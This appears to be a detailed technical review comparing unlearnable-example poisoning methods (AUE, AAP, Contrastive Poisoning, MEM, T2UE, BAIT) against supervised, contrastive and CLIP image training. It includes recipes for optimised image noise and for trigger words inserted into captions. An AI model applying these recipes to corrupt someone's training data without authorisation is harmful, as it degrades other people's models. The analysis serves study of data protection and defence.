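The idea rests on an experiment with clean data, in which a supervised ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with contrastive augmentations and both losses were computed at each checkpoint. InfoNCE fell along with the cross-entropy, although the network was never trained on InfoNCE. A good classifier has to assign the same class to two heavily altered views of a picture, which tends to give the views similar features. It also has to separate the classes, which pushes many of the negatives away.

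Wang and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified case, with features of length 1, a squared-error loss $\mathcal{E}$ and a linear classifier over $n$ classes. If the classifier's smallest singular value is 1, meaning that it never shrinks the difference between two feature vectors, then with probability at least $1-2\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$ the similarity between two views satisfies

$$s_+ > 1 - 2n\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

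With ten classes and a loss of 0.000001, the similarity is above 0.98 at least 99.8% of the time. But a classifier that gives every class a score of 0.1 has a loss of 0.09, which makes the bound −5 and guarantees nothing. The bound is positive only when the loss is below 0.0025. The theorem therefore supports the idea for a very well-trained classifier but gives it little support for earlier stages of training.

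The AUE program trains a classifier for one pass over perturbed, strongly augmented images, then updates each image's perturbation in five steps to lower the classification loss. At every step, it draws new random augmentations and passes the gradient back through them. It repeats the training and the updates for 60 rounds, so each perturbation gets 300 steps.

AAP trains its classifier on clean images for 40 passes with strong augmentations, then freezes it. AAP then changes each image's noise in 250 small steps, with new augmentations at each step. Like the original error-maximising noise, AAP has a simpler version and a version with shifted labels, which in AAP replaces class $y$ with class $y+1$.

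Stronger augmentation made AUE more damaging to SimCLR. Wang and colleagues controlled all the augmentations with a single strength setting, where 1 is the level used in ordinary contrastive training. As they raised it from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 83.5% to 64.1%, 56.7% and 52.4%. The alignment gap between clean and poisoned images grew from 0.14 to 0.27, and the uniformity gap grew from 0.07 to 0.34. They stopped at 0.6 on CIFAR-10 because stronger settings could weaken the noise, but used 1 on the other datasets.

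They also switched on the augmentations separately. The table shows SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Strong augmentations used to make the noise | AUE | AAP, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 52.3% |
| Cropping | 88.7% | 44.9% |
| Colour changes | 79.4% | 52.9% |
| Grayscale | 58.7% | 52.0% |
| Cropping and colour changes | 87.7% | 44.8% |
| Colour changes and grayscale | 60.8% | 51.4% |
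| Cropping and grayscale | 56.2% | 42.2% |
| All three | 52.4% | 39.1% |

For AUE, grayscale alone accounts for 25 of the 31 points gained with all three augmentations. This fits the earlier calculation, in which converting to grey erased a mark made of red and green. Cropping without grayscale makes the noise weaker.

With AAP, by contrast, grayscale alone changes almost nothing, while cropping alone lowers accuracy by 7 points. Error-maximising noise survives conversion to grey, possibly because it contains features of real objects, and many objects are recognisable without colour.

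The same change might extend newer supervised poisons to contrastive trainers. Zhu and colleagues' 2026 attack, Mutual Information Unlearnable Examples (MI-UE), is one candidate. Its noise lowers a loss whose main term, for an image with features $g_j$, is

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\neq y_j}\exp(g_j^{\top}g_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j}\exp(g_j^{\top}g_k/\tau)}\right)$$

This has the same form as InfoNCE, except that all images of the same class count as positives. The attack cut ResNet-18's supervised accuracy to 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on CIFAR-100, about chance for both. But on these datasets, Zhu and colleagues generated the noise using only small shifts and mirroring. Judging by the AUE results, a poisoner would probably need to add grayscale and the other strong augmentations to make the attack work against SimCLR as well.

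### Two research groups, two rankings

Wang et al. and Liu et al. both compared these attacks, and each group's own attack ranked first. The table gives $W$ over the five algorithms both groups tested. It omits Liu et al.'s results for supervised contrastive learning so that the columns are comparable.

| Poison | CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues |
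|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 94.6% | 77.4% | 75.6% |
| Contrastive Poisoning, made on SimCLR | 94.5% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 73.2% |
| TUE, made on SimCLR | 79.5% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 55.4% |
| Transferable Poisoning | 61.8% | 38.6% | 27.0% | 16.5% |
| AUE | 58.2% | 64.8% | 19.2% | 63.2% |
| AAP, shifted labels | 43.3% | 48.6% | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| AAP, simpler version | 35.5% | 41.6% | – | – |

(Wang and colleagues print 58.6% as AUE's worst case on CIFAR-10, but the highest of its five accuracies is 58.2%.)

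The two results for Transferable Poisoning probably come from two different attacks. Wang and colleagues describe it as contrastive error-minimising noise combined with supervised error-maximising noise, and they generated it with SimCLR. The shared-network design, which uses error-minimising noise for both parts, comes from a 2024 revision of Liu and colleagues' paper. In that revision, a variant with error-maximising noise in the supervised part has a $W$ of 56.5% on CIFAR-10, much closer to Wang and colleagues' 61.8%.

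The disagreement about AUE on CIFAR-100 is harder to explain. In Liu and colleagues' tests, AUE reduced supervised training to 3.4% accuracy, but SimCLR still reached 61.1%, 2 points below its clean accuracy. Ordinary error-minimising noise produces the same pattern, so the two groups may have generated AUE with different augmentation strengths.

AAP with shifted labels has the most consistent results. The two groups differ by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and are almost identical on CIFAR-100. The simpler version scores better on CIFAR-10, but generating it is unstable, and Wang and colleagues didn't produce it for other datasets.

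The scores also depend on which algorithms are included. When Liu and colleagues add supervised contrastive learning, $W$ on CIFAR-10 rises from 41.6% to 54.5% for the simpler AAP, but only from 38.6% to 41.7% for Transferable Poisoning. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 55.4% to 68.5% for TUE. Someone who trains with an algorithm the poisoner didn't consider may therefore do much better than the published score.

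AUE's most striking result is on ImageNet-100, where Wang and colleagues measured accuracy of 5.1% for supervised training, 5.2% for SimCLR, 6.2% for MoCo, 7.5% for BYOL and 4.7% for SimSiam, so $W$ was 7.5%. On clean images, supervised training reached 77.8% and the contrastive algorithms 62% to 66%. AAP with shifted labels was weaker, with a $W$ of 24.8%.

The larger number of classes may explain why AUE does so well there. If the noise reveals only an image's class, an encoder trained on batches of 512 images must pick a view's partner from about 11 candidates when there are 100 classes, compared with about 101 when there are ten. With 100 classes, the encoder can therefore get the contrastive loss much lower by using a class pattern that survives the augmentations, and using the picture as well lowers it less.

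The 7.5% still needs independent confirmation. On Mini-ImageNet, which also has 100 classes, Wang and colleagues measured a $W$ of 20.4% for AUE, while Liu and colleagues, who prepared the images differently, measured 56.8%. Both groups used the poisoned probe, which makes AUE and AAP look stronger than a clean probe does.

### Generation time

Both groups timed the attacks on CIFAR-sized data with a single graphics card. Wang and colleagues used an RTX 3090, and Liu and colleagues used an A100, which is faster.

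| Poison | Hours, Wang and colleagues | Hours, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Poisoning | 48 (SimCLR) | 39.4 (BYOL) |
| Transferable Poisoning | 16 | 15.6 |
| TUE | 8.5 (MoCo) | 2.2 (SimCLR) |
| AUE | 2.7 | – |
| AAP | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary error-minimising noise | – | 0.2 |

For 50,000 images, 48 hours is about 3.5 seconds per image and 2.7 hours is about 0.2 seconds. AUE and AAP are faster mainly because they take far fewer steps. AUE needs the equivalent of 360 passes through the data, 60 to train the classifier and 300 to change the noise. AAP needs 290 passes, 40 for the classifier and 250 for the noise. Both its number of passes and its running time are 81% of AUE's. Each pass also takes less computation with a supervised loss, because the program processes one view of each image instead of two and can use smaller batches.

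On ImageNet-100, AUE took about 12 hours and AAP about 10 on one A800 card. Contrastive Poisoning had taken 20 to 30 hours on four cards.

Computing time matters most to an owner whose collection keeps growing, such as a social media company that wants to add noise to every new upload. AAP has a further advantage here that is not reflected in the timings. It freezes its classifier before making any noise, so in principle the owner could keep the classifier and run only the 250 steps for each new picture. AUE and the contrastive attacks optimise the noise and the network together, so adding new pictures is less straightforward.

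### Smaller budgets and partly poisoned data

An owner may want fainter noise than the usual 8 levels. Both groups tested different noise limits on CIFAR-10. The table gives the higher of the supervised and SimCLR accuracies, which is the owner's worst case across only these two algorithms.

| Budget | AUE | AAP, shifted labels | AAP, simpler version | Transferable Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
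| 2/255 | 84.8% | 87.0% | 87.1% | – |
| 4/255 | 70.1% | 66.6% | 59.8% | 54.5% |
| 6/255 | 59.4% | 51.1% | 44.2% | – |
| 8/255 | 52.4% | 39.1% | 32.3% | 37.3% |

At a noise budget of 2 levels, none of the three attacks tested lowers SimCLR's accuracy by more than about 7 points, so the trainer loses little accuracy by switching to it. Supervised training is much more sensitive to faint noise, and AUE lowers its accuracy to 34.5% at the same budget. Raising the budget above 8 levels brings the attacker smaller gains, and supervised training still reaches 32.7% under Transferable Poisoning at 16 levels.

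A small share of clean images in the training set can reverse which algorithm works better for the trainer. With AUE noise on every image, SimCLR reaches 52.4% accuracy and supervised training only 18.9%. When 5% of the images (2,500) are clean, supervised training rises to 75.6% and overtakes SimCLR, which reaches 69.7%. The same reversal occurs with both versions of AAP, where supervised training reaches 82.1% and 84.2%. Accuracy measured on fully poisoned data is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a dataset with even this many clean images.

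The poisoned images may even help the trainer in such a mixture. With 90% of the data poisoned by AUE or AAP, SimCLR scored higher than the 70.6% that He and colleagues measured after training on the clean tenth alone, by a wider margin with AAP. The two groups used different probes and training settings, so the comparison is rough. But if it holds, an owner who publishes AAP images alongside other people's clean ones still helps the trainer's model.

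## Is the encoder ruined, or only the classifier trained on it?

Most of the scores for AUE and AAP come from a poisoned probe, in which the linear classifier, like the encoder, is trained on poisoned images. A low score with this probe may mean that the encoder learned nothing useful, or that it learned useful features that the classifier failed to use. If only the classifier is bad, the trainer might be able to fit a new one with a few clean labelled images, but a bad encoder has to be retrained on other data.

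### An example with two features

Suppose every picture shows a cat or a dog, and an encoder gives each picture two features, $a$ and $b$, scaled so that the vector $(a, b)$ has length 1. The encoder puts poisoned cats at (−0.6, 0.8) and poisoned dogs at the opposite point, (0.6, −0.8). A linear classifier fitted to these points computes $-0.6a + 0.8b$ and predicts "cat" when the result is positive. It classifies every poisoned picture correctly.

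Its accuracy on clean pictures depends on where the encoder puts them:

| Case | Clean cats | Clean dogs | Accuracy, poisoned probe | Accuracy, clean probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfitted classifier | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0% | 100% |
| Ruined encoder | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 50% | 50% |

The misfitted classifier gives a clean cat a score of −0.6 and a clean dog a score of 0.6, so every answer is wrong. But the encoder still separates the animals perfectly, and a classifier fitted to clean pictures would only need to check whether $a$ is positive. The ruined encoder gives cats and dogs the same features, so no classifier can tell them apart.

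A trainer who tests the classifier on held-out poisoned images would measure 100% accuracy in both cases. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in a variant of their attack that uses error-maximising noise for the supervised part. The linear classifier's accuracy stayed close to 100% on its poisoned training images but was 56.5% on clean test images.

### Both probes on the same encoder

The two probes together can separate the causes. Write $A_0$ for the accuracy without any poison, $A_c$ for the accuracy of a poisoned encoder with a clean probe, and $A_p$ for its accuracy with a poisoned probe. The total loss is then

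$$A_0 - A_p = (A_0 - A_c) + (A_c - A_p)$$

The first bracket is the damage to the encoder, and the second is the extra damage from fitting the classifier to poisoned images.

Wang and colleagues ran both probes on SimCLR encoders trained on poisoned CIFAR-10. The damage from Contrastive Poisoning and TUE was about the same with either probe. The clean probe reduced the damage from error-maximising noise, its self-ensemble variant, AUE and AAP. The paper shows the accuracies in a chart, and its text doesn't include the number of points the clean probe recovered.

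The two attacks that still work when the probe is trained on clean data generate their noise with a contrastive loss, while the others use a supervised loss. Wang and colleagues explain that contrastive noise disrupts the encoder itself, so it doesn't extract useful features even from clean images. With the supervised attacks, the encoder still extracts useful features from clean images, but these differ too much from the features of poisoned images for the same classifier to work on both.

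This makes sense given what each kind of noise contains. Sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning doesn't reveal an image's class, so the linear classifier can't use the noise as a shortcut to the labels, and most of the harm has to come from the encoder. AUE and AAP use the labels to make their noise. SimCLR ignores labels, but the linear classifier is trained on them and can rely on any trace of the noise that reaches the features. TUE's noise also reveals the class, but the clean probe barely helps, which suggests that the contrastive part of the noise does most of the harm to SimCLR.

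Their discussion doesn't cover Transferable Poisoning, which alternates between a contrastive and a supervised loss. That attack could plausibly damage the encoder, the classifier or both.

*Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense*, by Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, provides more evidence that the classifier is misfitted. They trained an encoder without labels on images with error-maximising noise and found a large gap between its accuracy on poisoned and clean images. They concluded that the encoder had learned features of the poison alongside real ones, and that classifiers built on it failed on clean images as a result.

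They also compared each clean image's features with those of its poisoned version. Averaged over seven poisons, the cosine similarity was 0.86 for self-supervised training and 0.70 for supervised training. Adding the stronger augmentations to supervised training raised the similarity to 0.79, so augmentation accounts for roughly half the difference. These averages mix several kinds of poison, so they can't show which ones ruin the encoder.

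### Three scores for error-maximising noise

Three groups trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with error-maximising noise and measured accuracies of 81.5%, 75.3% and 48.4%. The table compares these results with the results for two other poisons that all three groups tested.

| Poison | He and colleagues, clean probe | Liu and colleagues, poisoned probe | Wang and colleagues, poisoned probe |
|---|---|---|---|
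| Error-minimising | 91.3% | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Error-maximising | 81.5% | 75.3% | 48.4% |
| Contrastive Poisoning, made on SimCLR | 44.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

Liu and colleagues used the version with shifted labels, as did Wang and colleagues. He and colleagues don't say which version they used, and the choice of version alone could change the result by several points. The other reported settings are very similar. All three groups trained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 passes with a learning rate of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.5, then fitted the classifier for 100 passes with an initial learning rate of 1.0.

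The choice of probe could explain the difference between 81.5% and 48.4%. If the noise was equally strong in both studies, SimCLR lost about 10 points because of the encoder and another 33 because of the classifier. In their own comparison, Wang and colleagues also found that a clean probe reduced the damage from this noise, which supports the direction of the probe's effect.

But the probe can't explain why Liu and colleagues measured 75.3%, because they also fitted the classifier to poisoned images. If we take their result at face value, the effect of the probe is about 6 points instead of 33.

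On CIFAR-10, the two groups that used a poisoned probe disagree for all four contrastive algorithms, not just SimCLR. Liu and colleagues' accuracies under this noise are 22 to 27 points higher, so random variation between runs is an unlikely cause. A general difference in training is also unlikely, because the groups' results for Contrastive Poisoning in the table agree, and on CIFAR-100 they measured similar accuracies for SimCLR under error-maximising noise (26.2% and 25.6%).

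The most likely remaining cause is the CIFAR-10 noise itself. Neither paper gives the settings used to generate it, such as which wrong class replaced each label. Wang and colleagues' AAP experiments do lend some support to their low figure. When they switched off the strong augmentations, AAP became nearly the same attack as ordinary error-maximising noise, and it left SimCLR at 52.3%.

Liu and colleagues' higher figure also seems to depend on details of training. When they tried to defend against this noise with Cutout, an augmentation that blanks out a square of each image, accuracy fell by 18 or 19 points, to 57.5%. They label this run as SimCLR, but most of the undefended accuracies in the same table match their BYOL results, so it is unclear which algorithm they used. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Cutout changed SimCLR's accuracy by less than a point.

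The published information doesn't establish the cause. The two groups could find out by training on each other's poisoned images. If the accuracies depended on whose images were used, the noise would be responsible, and if they depended on which group did the training, the training code would be.

### What the alignment and uniformity gaps can show

The alignment and uniformity gaps (the loss on clean images minus the loss on poisoned ones) compare clean and poisoned features without using a classifier. Across Wang and colleagues' sixteen attacks, the two gaps had correlations of −0.82 and −0.88 with SimCLR's accuracy. A linear fit would therefore account for about 67% of the variation in accuracy using the alignment gap, or 77% using the uniformity gap.

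Most of that comes from the contrast between two groups of attacks. Ten of them barely harm SimCLR, and none of these has a gap larger than 0.13. The other six leave it below 49% and have alignment gaps of at least 0.17 and uniformity gaps of at least 0.25. Calculating the correlations separately from the published values gives much weaker results:

| Attacks | Correlation with alignment gap | Correlation with uniformity gap |
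|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | −0.82 | −0.88 |
| The six that harm SimCLR | −0.61 | −0.17 |
| The ten that barely harm it | −0.18 | −0.36 |

The gaps are therefore a good indication of whether a poison works on SimCLR at all, but a poor way to rank the ones that do. For example, the uniformity gap is 0.25 for the self-ensemble attack and 0.87 for Contrastive Poisoning, yet SimCLR's accuracy is almost the same under both. With only six attacks, even a correlation of −0.61 could easily be due to chance.

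Changing one attack gradually is a better test because fewer things vary at once. Both gaps did well on this test with AUE, growing as stronger augmentations lowered SimCLR's accuracy. Wang and colleagues also followed a single SimCLR run on AUE images. Accuracy on clean test images fell to an unusable level within a few passes through the data, then slowly recovered. The uniformity gap gradually shrank while the alignment gap stayed fairly stable, so the uniformity gap seems to follow the recovery more closely.

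None of this shows that the gaps cause the low accuracy, since the noise could change both. The correlations also don't show whether the encoder is ruined or the classifier is misfitted, because all sixteen accuracies come from the poisoned probe. A clean probe would raise some of those accuracies without changing the gaps, which depend only on the encoder and the images.

A small gap doesn't guarantee that a classifier will transfer, either. In the example with cats and dogs, suppose both views of a picture always have the same features, so the alignment loss is 0 on both clean and poisoned pictures. In the case where the classifier is misfitted, cats and dogs lie at opposite points in both sets, so the uniformity losses are also equal. Both gaps are then zero, yet the classifier gets every clean picture wrong.

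With the ruined encoder, all clean pictures lie at one point, so their uniformity loss is 0. A random pair of poisoned pictures is equally likely to lie at the same point or at opposite points, so their loss is $\log(0.5 + 0.5e^{-8})$, or about −0.69. The uniformity gap of 0.69 does reveal the problem in this case. To detect the misfitted classifier, one can compare each picture's clean and poisoned features directly, as Styborski and colleagues did. In the example, the cosine similarity between these features is −0.6.

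### Which probe is more realistic?

Wang and colleagues defend the poisoned probe because the trainer has no clean copies of the owner's images, but any clean pictures of the same classes would work, and the trainer will probably come across some. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the data collector later uses the model on unseen clean data. A company that runs a classifier on new photographs could pay people to label a few thousand of them.

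Their worst-case score already depends on the trainer having some clean labelled images to pick the best model. The trainer could also use those images to fit the classifier.

He and colleagues' clean probe on CIFAR-10 is too generous in the other direction, because it fits the classifier to clean versions of all 50,000 training images. A trainer who had those could run SimCLR on them and get 91.8% accuracy without using the poisoned images. The clean probe is therefore a good measure of damage to the encoder, but it doesn't reflect what someone training on that dataset would likely do.

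Reusing the encoder on a different dataset is more realistic. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* as common practice among people with few labelled images for their own task. The new task needs a new classifier, so only damage to the encoder carries over.

He and colleagues tested this kind of reuse only with Contrastive Poisoning. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report it for AUE or AAP. Both attacks lose much of their effect when the probe is trained on clean data for the original task, so an encoder trained on data they poisoned may work fairly well on a new task. An owner who wants to prevent all use of the encoder would need to see AUE and AAP tested on new tasks before choosing either over Contrastive Poisoning.

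### What would a small clean labelled set change?

A linear classifier has far fewer parameters than an encoder. ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so a classifier for ten classes has 512 × 10 weights and 10 offsets, or 5,130 parameters, while the encoder has about 11 million. A set of clean images much too small to train a good encoder may therefore be large enough to fit a classifier.

The trainer could even keep the poisoned images and add the clean ones. In the example with the misfitted classifier, the rule $a + 2b$ gives +1 for both clean and poisoned cats and −1 for both clean and poisoned dogs. A few clean images would be enough to steer the classifier towards such a rule. They wouldn't help with the ruined encoder, because it gives clean cats and dogs identical features.

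Wang and colleagues' experiments with partly poisoned data come close to testing this. The table shows SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all 50,000 images are poisoned and when 2,500 of them are clean.

| Poison | No clean images | 2,500 clean images |
|---|---|---|
| AUE | 52.4% | 69.7% |
| AAP, shifted labels | 39.1% | 76.8% |
| AAP, simpler version | 32.3% | 74.2% |

The large recovery under AAP would be expected if most of its damage were in the classifier, but the encoder also trained on the clean images, so they may have improved both. An experiment could better separate these effects by training the encoder only on poisoned images and the classifier on varying numbers of clean ones. None of the three groups reports doing this for AUE or AAP.

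For Contrastive Poisoning, the closest test is the STL-10 probe, which used 5,000 clean labelled images. The poisoned encoder still scored 35 points below a clean one, so clean labels seem to help little once the encoder is damaged.

For a trainer with 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the poisoned encoder is worth keeping only if a new classifier trained on it can beat the 70.6% accuracy that SimCLR reached using only 5,000 clean images. The 81.5% reported by He and colleagues suggests that this is possible under error-maximising noise, but that result used 50,000 clean labels. With the same number of clean labels, accuracy was only 44.9% under sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning.

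A trainer with 1,000 clean labelled images could fit a new classifier on half and test it on the other half. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error from testing on 500 images is about 2 points, so a 20-point improvement over the old classifier would be easy to detect. If accuracy stayed low, the encoder might be ruined, or 500 images might be too few to fit the classifier. Running the same test on an encoder trained on clean data would help show which.

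## Does the attack reach image-text training and models that start from pretrained weights?

Most of the experiments so far trained a small encoder from random weights, using only images. In practice, a trainer may collect captions with the images or start from pretrained weights. Either choice can make the noise less useful to the network.

### Images with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example of contrastive training on images and text. It has one encoder for images and another for captions. An image and its own caption form a positive pair, and the other captions in the batch are negatives. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs. The loss is

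$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term measures how well the model picks the caption for each image, and the right-hand term measures how well it picks the image for each caption.

In SimCLR, both views of an image contain traces of the same noise, so the encoder can match them by that pattern. In CLIP, only the image contains noise, so to use it the image encoder has to map the noise on each picture to the features of its caption. A supervised network on CIFAR-10 only has to map the noise to ten labels, but Flickr30k, a common set of captioned photographs, has 29,000 training images with five captions each.

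Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* that the features of so many captions are too dispersed for the model to link them easily to noise. They tested this by adapting two kinds of noise to the CLIP loss. The error-minimising version alternates between training a CLIP model and adjusting the image noise to lower its loss, so it is the image-text counterpart of Contrastive Poisoning. The error-maximising version adjusts the noise to raise the loss of a CLIP model already trained on clean data.

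They then trained CLIP models from scratch on the poisoned pairs and tested them on clean ones. The table shows how often the right caption appeared among the model's top ten for an image. The last two rows are for the paper's own method, Multi-step Error Minimization (MEM), which also adds words to the captions.

| Poison | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 46.5% | 65.1% |
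| Error-maximising image noise | 12.9% | 36.7% | 63.8% |
| Error-minimising image noise | 13.8% | 9.6% | 1.7% |
| MEM, three added words | 4.1% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| MEM, five added words | 3.8% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Random guessing | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Image noise alone is weak on Flickr8k (6,000 training images). But on MS-COCO (82,783), the largest dataset Liu, Jia and colleagues tried, error-minimising noise does as much damage by this measure as MEM with three added words. They suggest that a larger dataset has more captions close together in feature space, which makes the noise easier to link to them. Their objection to image-only noise therefore holds for error-maximising noise and for small datasets, but much less for error-minimising noise on MS-COCO.

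### Adding trigger words to the captions

MEM adds noise to an image and a few words, called a trigger, to the start of its caption. On Flickr30k, for example, it changed a caption about a bride to begin "The baked instaa bride". A model can then match the image to the caption by linking the noise to the trigger.

The poisoner solves

$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\ \mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\Big[\min_{f} L_{\text{CLIP}}\big(f;\,I+\delta,\;T\oplus t\big)\Big]$$

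where $I$ is the image, $T$ the caption, $t$ the trigger, and $\oplus$ means putting the trigger in front of the caption. The program works in three repeated steps:

1. It trains a CLIP model on the poisoned pairs.
2. It updates the image noise by signed-gradient steps, within the usual budget of 8/255. Before each step it shuffles the captions in the batch but leaves every trigger with its own image. The noise therefore has to match the trigger, since the rest of the caption is now wrong.
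3. It replaces trigger words with others that lower the loss.

Words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so the third step uses an approximation called HotFlip. The model represents each word by a list of numbers called its embedding. HotFlip estimates that replacing a word that has embedding $e$ with one that has embedding $e'$ changes the loss $L$ by $(e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_e L$.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the current word is at (0.2, 0.1), and the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −1.0). Replacing the word with one at (0.0, 0.6) would change the loss by an estimated −0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1.0) = −0.6, while one at (0.3, 0.0) would change it by an estimated +0.15. The program shortlists the most promising words and calculates the real loss for each, because the estimate is only reliable for small changes.

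The triggers presumably differ between pairs, since the shuffling step keeps a "matching" trigger with each image. A trigger shared by every caption would not help the model tell the captions apart.

Retrieval after poisoning is somewhat better than chance, though Liu, Jia and colleagues describe the results as nearly half of random guessing, which could suggest that it is worse. On MS-COCO, the median rank of the right caption was 1,883 under the five-word version, compared with 3,419 for guessing and 5 without poison.

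The method also worked when the trainer used a different image encoder. Noise and triggers made with a ResNet-50 raised the median rank on Flickr30k from 9 to 343 for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer trained from scratch.

### What remains when the trigger is gone

A trainer who cleans up captions might delete or rewrite a strange opening such as "Conde matsu grinding". To avoid this, the poisoner can restrict the search to words that are natural in that position according to a language model. This produced openings such as "There he saw" but weakened the attack, lowering the median rank on MS-COCO from 1,705 to 1,356 for three-word triggers.

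In *T2UE*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of MEM's effect depends on the triggers by training CLIP on MEM's noisy images with the original captions. The table shows how often the right caption ranked in the top ten.

| Noise on the images, captions unchanged | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | Small version of MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 49.3% | 33.3% |
| MEM, made with five-word triggers | 17.6% | 47.1% | 29.2% |
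| Error-maximising, shifted target | 14.3% | 39.7% | 7.4% |
| T2UE | 11.6% | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Error-minimising | 7.9% | 5.5% | 3.7% |

Without the triggers, MEM has almost no effect. This is expected, because the shuffling step trains the noise to match the trigger instead of the caption. An owner who expects the trainer to rewrite captions would do much better with ordinary error-minimising noise, even though it is weaker than MEM when the triggers remain.

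Making noise for a picture takes a lot of computation, so the owner may have to upload the picture to an outside service, which exposes the image they want to protect. T2UE, Ma and colleagues' method, avoids this by generating the noise from a text description alone. The owner sends the description to the service, gets the noise back, and adds it to the picture on their own computer.

The noise comes from a generator $G$, a network adapted from a text-to-image system. It takes the caption's embedding and a random vector $z$, and produces noise within the 8/255 budget. Its training objective is

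$$\min_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\Big[L_{\text{CLIP}}\big(I+G(\mathrm{emb}(T),z),\;T\big)\Big]$$

The CLIP model in this loss is pretrained and stays fixed. Training the generator requires captioned images, and Ma and colleagues used MS-COCO. Once trained, the generator does not need the owner's picture.

T2UE is weaker than error-minimising noise made with access to the images, reducing accuracy on Flickr30k by 31 points rather than 44. Some of this gap arises because T2UE works without the images to keep them private.

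Ma and colleagues also report that T2UE still works when the descriptions vary, but their evidence is weak. They generated several new captions for each image and trained CLIP on those, and the model performed so poorly without poison that there was little room to measure protection. On Flickr30k, the right caption was in the top ten only 8.1% of the time without poison and 3.0% with T2UE. On Flickr8k, the figures were 5.4% and 5.6%.

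### Fine-tuning CLIP on faces

Most people who use CLIP fine-tune it, meaning they start from published weights and continue training on their own data. Liu, Jia and colleagues tested poisoning in this setting with photographs of 200 public figures. They gave each person a new name that the pretrained model could not have learned already, and wrote captions from templates. They made the poison with a pretrained ResNet-50 and then fine-tuned three of OpenAI's models for ten passes through the data.

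| Trainer's image encoder | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on clean data | Fine-tuned on MEM, three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.6% | 80.7% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 3.3% | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3.0% | 94.0% | 93.3% |

The figures show how often the right name appeared in the top ten. The poison kept both ResNets near chance but had almost no effect on ViT-B/32. Liu, Jia and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and starting weights explain this. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because their poison did harm ViT-B/32 when it was trained from scratch. Different starting weights alone don't explain it either, because the poison worked on ResNet-101, whose weights also differed from those of the model used to make the poison.

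A person therefore can't rely on MEM to stop a company from learning their face unless the company uses a similar model. The experiment also poisoned the photographs of everyone in the training set, which a single person could not do.

*To See is Not to Learn* (2026) takes up fine-tuning of large vision-language models, which respond in text to pictures and questions.

### Why pretrained weights weaken the noise

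The effect of pretrained weights is easier to isolate with labelled images. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares ResNet-18 networks trained from random weights with networks that started from ImageNet-trained weights and had every layer fine-tuned. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

| Noise | Random starting weights | ImageNet starting weights |
|---|---|---|
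| None | – | 84.1% |
| TUE | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| Error-minimising | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| Yu's synthetic noise | 13.5% | 54.2% |
| Noise from a game-theoretic generator | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| BAIT (the paper's own method) | 10.2% | 14.4% |

TUE combines a contrastive loss with class structure. It lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points when the model starts from pretrained weights, but to chance when the model is trained from scratch.

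Li and colleagues attribute this to the features the network starts with. A randomly initialised network can't recognise objects or noise, and the noise is easier to learn. A pretrained network already has features that help predict the labels, so gradient descent can lower the loss by building on them.

Several of their measurements support this. The noise became more effective as they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, one after another. During training, error-minimising noise left the weights of a new network nearly unchanged, but a pretrained network's weights moved about as far as they did on clean data. The pretrained network's accuracy on training and test images also rose together, which suggests that it was learning about the images.

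Using a pretrained network to make the noise didn't solve the problem. Accuracy was still 59.8% with error-minimising noise and 82.7% with TUE.

### Noise that contradicts the picture

In ordinary error-minimising noise, the noise and the picture always point to the same label. A picture of a cat carries noise that means "cat", and a network that already recognises cats has no need for the noise. BAIT makes noise that can override the picture. Write $x^i$ for an image of class $i$, $y^i$ for its label and $\delta^i$ for the noise of that class. The poisoner solves

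$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*}(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta}(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i)\big], \qquad i\neq j$$

The right-hand part simulates the trainer, who fine-tunes on cat pictures with cat noise and dog pictures with dog noise. The left-hand part adds dog noise to a cat picture and adjusts the noise until the network predicts "dog". The poisoner releases only the matching pairs, so every picture still has its correct label.

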